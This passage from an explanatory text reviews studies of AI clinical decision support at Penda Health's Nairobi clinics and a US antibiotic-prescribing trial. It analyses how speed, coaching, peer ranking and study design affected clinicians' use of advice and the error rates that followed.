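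An assistant is also a poor check on its own advice. A nurse who examines a flagged patient may notice something the software had no data on, and her mistakes will often differ from the software's. If the same model gives the advice and answers questions about it, a wrong assumption in the advice is likely to appear in the answers too. An assistant could win some of the emotional trust that customers gave the banker, but people would then follow it more often without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

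A farm advisory service could measure how much human advisers add by giving some farmers an AI assistant, others an adviser who uses the same assistant, and others an adviser who works without it. It should compare the groups' costs and harvests, and how often each group followed advice that turned out to be wrong. If farmers with only the assistant did as well as those who also had an adviser, the service could save its advisers' time for visits where someone needs to walk the field.

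## Comparing the causes in one network of clinics in Kenya

Organisations rarely test one change to their advisory software at a time, but Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has come closer than most. Between 2019 and 2025 it changed the advice its software gave, how the advice reached clinicians and how much social pressure they felt to follow it, and researchers measured many of the results. Most of its clinicians are *clinical officers*, who are not doctors but diagnose and treat patients of all ages after three years of training and a year's internship.

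### Written rules, then advice on request

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built decision trees into its electronic records to remind clinicians of the recommended care for some common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the reminders. The reminders also covered only a small part of what clinicians saw each day.

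In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which let clinicians click a button during a visit to get comments on their notes so far from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. There was reason to expect good advice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a study in Rwanda in which leading models outscored local clinicians on written cases by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of Penda's consultations with the tool. The physicians judged that 99 percent of its responses agreed with local guidelines and 7.8 percent contained something potentially harmful.

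Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used this version in about 60 percent of visits, but judging from the logs, this seems to have been true only late on or in some clinics. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months and averaged 21.7 percent. Their count includes dental, laboratory and other visits where clinicians hardly used the tool. By September 2024, seven of the 16 clinics were using it in more than 60 percent of consultations.

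Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed staff. Some clinicians opened the tool only for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when they felt confident. Others complained about slow internet connections. Training and support from colleagues helped staff overcome early fears that the AI would replace them.

Clinicians often opened the tool without changing anything in response to its advice, as in 62 percent of the consultations that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed. They also seemed to follow harmful advice more often than beneficial advice, acting on about 22 percent of the beneficial recommendations and 58 percent of the harmful ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, *a* would be 0.22 and *b* would be 0.58, which is worse than tossing a coin at every disagreement.

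However, the two percentages measure different things. Beneficial advice counted only if it reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes, so the clinician had to change something to follow it. Harmful advice counted if it appeared in the final notes, and some of it merely endorsed a mistake the clinician had already made. When the researchers re-examined the responses rated as major safety concerns, most involved omissions of this kind. Clinicians who kept their first plan would therefore appear to reject good advice and accept bad advice.

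The same review suggests that clinicians should have followed the tool more often. In 362 consultations, they continued with a potentially harmful plan although the AI had given helpful guidance. They rejected harmful recommendations in only 48. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have followed harmful advice in those 48 consultations but improved their plans in up to 362 others. This would have been better overall unless the average harm was more than about seven times as serious as the average benefit.

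### Advice that appears automatically

Penda's next version, introduced in January 2025, checked every visit without the clinician having to ask. Korom and colleagues cite Kawamoto's 2005 review among the reasons for this design. Whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o reviewed the record and returned one of three signals. Green meant no concern. Yellow was a bell that the clinician could click or ignore. Red was a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could still leave the decision unchanged.

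Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging one red warning set off a new check of unfinished notes, which could produce another red warning. Clinicians also waited after good decisions to see whether a warning would appear, until Penda added the green tick.

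From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. The software ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen.

At first, visible warnings made almost no difference. In both groups, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with at least one red warning unresolved. Penda's staff reviewed the warnings and found them generally good, so poor advice does not seem to explain the lack of effect.

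Part of the problem was that clinicians did not always see the warnings in time. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and red warnings did not appear reliably in the early weeks. One infant with low oxygen died after the AI recommended oxygen, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the warning. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Persuading clinicians to trust the AI would not have helped when they did not see its warnings in time.

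### Faster responses, coaching and ranking

Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds during the first month. From 1 March, managers and respected colleagues at each clinic, whom Penda called peer champions, explained the tool and coached clinicians who were leaving warnings unresolved. Each clinician with the tool learned their rate of unresolved warnings and which tenth of clinicians that rate put them in. Many were surprised by their position. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, so that warnings would arrive before the patient left.

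The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. Clinicians responded unevenly to the ranking. The most responsive tenth ended with no unresolved warnings, while those with the highest rates of unresolved warnings got worse again towards the end.

Independent physicians also rated a random sample of notes for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the reduction in errors compared with clinicians without the tool, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

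| Type of error | First month (%) | Next seven weeks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7 (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8 (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8 (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3 (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4 (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0 (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3 (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7 (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the champions, coaching and ranking. That is plausible, but the faster responses overlapped in time with these measures, and clinicians were also gaining practice. The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. If the tool's effect on treatment errors had not changed, there would still be a 7 percent chance of a gap at least this large, by a rough calculation from the intervals.

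The treatment result implies that errors fell from about 57 percent of visits to about 49 percent with the AI, which is still very high. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that the unusually high starting rate and how the researchers measured diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping.

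The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The tool prevented roughly one treatment error in every 14 visits, so preventing each one took about 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time, though the tool also reduced other kinds of error in those visits.

OpenAI funded the study, and seven of its 18 authors worked there. The company also selected the physicians who rated the notes. Hiding which clinicians had the tool gave some protection against bias, but an evaluation by a company with no product at stake would have been more convincing.

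### A randomised trial with no added incentives

The next study had more independent funding. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that the Gates Foundation funded. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. It ran from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Half of the clinicians had AI Consult, and the trial added no incentives to use it.

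The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

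The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent of those in the other group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, which is the adjusted figure. Before adjustment, the AI group had slightly more failures, 102 compared with 94.

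Clinical documentation improved. Six Kenyan family physicians oversaw the assessment of 2,000 consultations, and clinicians with the tool had about 70 percent higher odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, treatment plans and notes. But specific decisions changed little. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76 percent of feverish patients with the tool and 79 percent without it, and their management of high blood pressure and malnutrition did not differ significantly either. Spending on antibiotics fell by an estimated 15 cents per patient, more than the language model's cost of 4 cents.

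This trial is only an approximate test of Penda's tool without the social pressure. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so many clinicians had probably just been through the coaching and ranking. Some clinicians in the new control group had probably used the tool before and learned from it. Penda's usual audits and feedback also continued.

### Which decisions were justified

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red warnings. They rated 49.4 percent definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4 percent mostly so, and 4.2 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5 percent of the advice fully, 57.3 percent partly and 23.2 percent not at all.

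The physicians considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4 percent of these cases. This is easy to misread as the share of rejections that were justified. It actually covers every decision, including decisions to follow the advice. The counts in Agweyu and colleagues' diagram of the results fit together as follows:

| What the clinician did | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
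| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| All decisions | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

The physicians judged only 18 of the 232 complete rejections (about 8 percent) to be justified, which is strong evidence of underuse, at least by their standard. But more than two thirds of the decisions they judged unjustified came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. The physicians apparently thought that most of these clinicians should have followed more of it.

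A clinician may still have a good reason to leave out part of the advice, such as knowing that the patient can't pay for another test or that the test would not change the treatment, and may not write that reason down. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses AI Consult, told NPR that its recommendations are helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Advice can therefore be safe and appropriate but not worth the time it takes. The physicians in the trial were not asked to judge whether it was worth the time.

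### Three ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing

Penda added several measures at once, whereas an American trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016) assigned three measures separately. The trial covered 47 primary care practices, according to PSNet's *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* (2017). The researchers wanted to reduce antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, questions the usual assumption that clinicians prescribe antibiotics for these infections because they don't know the guidelines.

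The three measures were:

- *Suggested alternatives*: when a clinician ordered an antibiotic, the software offered other treatments and information for the patient.
- *Written justification*: the software asked the clinician to explain the prescription in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it.
- *Peer comparison*: clinicians received emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

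*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how the justification requirement worked in an earlier pilot. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would state that no justification had been given. Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic no longer had to justify it.

The researchers used a *factorial design*, randomly assigning each practice to have or not have each of the three measures, which gave eight combinations. They could estimate the effect of peer comparison by comparing all the practices that had it with all those that did not. The other two measures were about equally common in both groups, so their effects would largely cancel out.

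The table shows the percentage of visits with inappropriate prescriptions, rounded to whole numbers. The figures come from MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* and Balbi's *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*.

| Measure | Before (%) | After 18 months (%) | Fall (points) | Extra fall compared with no measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
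| None | 24 | 13 | 11 | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22 | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| Written justification | 23 | 5 | 18 | 7 |
| Peer comparison | 20 | 4 | 16 | 5 |

Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) emphasises that the two social measures had significant effects and suggested alternatives did not. But prescribing fell about as much with suggested alternatives as with peer comparison. The trial therefore shows that social measures can work, but it is much weaker evidence that they work better than suggesting alternatives.

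The results after the measures ended make a better case for peer comparison. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing increased over the following year, and that only clinicians who had received the comparisons were still doing significantly better than the control group.

Prescribing fell by 11 points even in practices with no measure. Clinicians there, like those in the other groups, had completed training on the guidelines and knew that researchers were studying them. Some of the change in Penda's before-and-after figures may likewise have other causes. In the pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016), prescribing for the same kinds of infection fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year, yet none of the three measures had a significant effect on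 it. Without a comparison, most of that fall could have been attributed to any of them.

A 2026 review of trials on prescribing for children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, also found that accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone. Most of this evidence concerns decisions where the right answer is already clear. Ranking clinicians may do less for a difficult diagnosis, because a clinician who wants to do better still has to work out the right answer.

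### Separating the causes

Random assignment at Penda lets us estimate the effect of the package as a whole. Comparisons between stages are less reliable because several things changed from one stage to the next.

| Comparison | Change of interest | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the 2019 reminders | Rules for common conditions | Other quality programmes |
| On-request and automatic AI | Who starts the consultation | Instructions to the model, format and speed of the advice |
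| First month and next seven weeks of 2025 | Champions, coaching and ranking | Speed, practice and when clinicians wrote notes |
| Early 2025 study and later trial | No added incentives | Clinicians' experience, groups and measures of success |

Unresolved warnings fell from almost 40 to 20 percent. Faster warnings might have produced most of that fall, with ranking clinicians on how they respond to warnings adding a little, or the reverse. The two changes may also depend on each other, since ranking can do little if the warnings arrive after the patient has left, and fast warnings can do little if clinicians dismiss them unread. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the fall of roughly 20 points between them.

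Penda could have learned more by first repairing the software for everyone, then giving the rankings to a random half of the clinicians with the tool. A full factorial trial could also have varied whether clinicians received coaching. With only 57 clinicians in the AI group, the estimates would have been imprecise, but they would have shown whether the rankings had a large effect by themselves.

Researchers can vary two causes at once more easily in a laboratory than in working clinics. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with a biased model, for instance, varied the quality of the AI's predictions and whether clinicians saw explanations. But everyone in the experiment saw the advice, so it could not have detected the effects of slow responses and late notes, which mattered at Penda.

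These practical details make the Penda studies valuable, even though they can't rank the causes. The studies are strong evidence that good advice in the right place is not enough, since clinicians who saw generally good automatic warnings at first resolved hardly more of the flagged problems than clinicians who saw no warnings. They also suggest that an organisation can reduce underuse within weeks if it finds out why people are ignoring the advice and acts on the findings, as CONFIG's developers failed to do. Like FARMSCAPE, Penda provided people who could explain the software and answer for it.

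### Whether following more advice improved care

Korom and colleagues report that physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits when the AI's last signal was red, 54 percent when it was yellow and 34 percent when it was green. The colour therefore helped predict treatment errors, though a green signal did not rule them out. It was unrelated to the rate of errors in choosing tests. A clinician who knew this could reasonably have paid more attention to warnings about treatment than to warnings about tests.

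Following the warnings probably improved some decisions, because independent physicians found fewer errors as the number of unresolved warnings fell. But Penda ranked clinicians on whether the AI's final signal was red, and a clinician could sometimes clear a warning by adding detail to the notes without treating the patient differently. Ratings of the notes by OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 showed a 21.5 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7 percent in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason for the difference is that clinicians had learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

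Neither Penda study showed that patients recovered better. In the first, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a researcher on the later trial, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Better decisions would then change few outcomes. The trial could reliably detect a reduction in treatment failures only if they fell by at least half, and its senior author, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

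Meeker and colleagues had a more direct reason to think that adherence improved care, because unnecessary antibiotics have known harms. They also checked whether withholding antibiotics led patients to return with bacterial infections. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription*, return visits rose only modestly in practices that combined written justification with peer comparison. Even this modest rise may mean that a few clinicians withheld antibiotics from patients who needed them.

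Whether patients seek care elsewhere can be a misleading measure of how well they were treated. At Penda, 7.9 percent of patients who received medicines that the physicians considered inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably went elsewhere for a drug that the clinician had rightly refused. A clinic that judged its AI by patient retention could therefore end up rewarding clinicians for overriding good advice.
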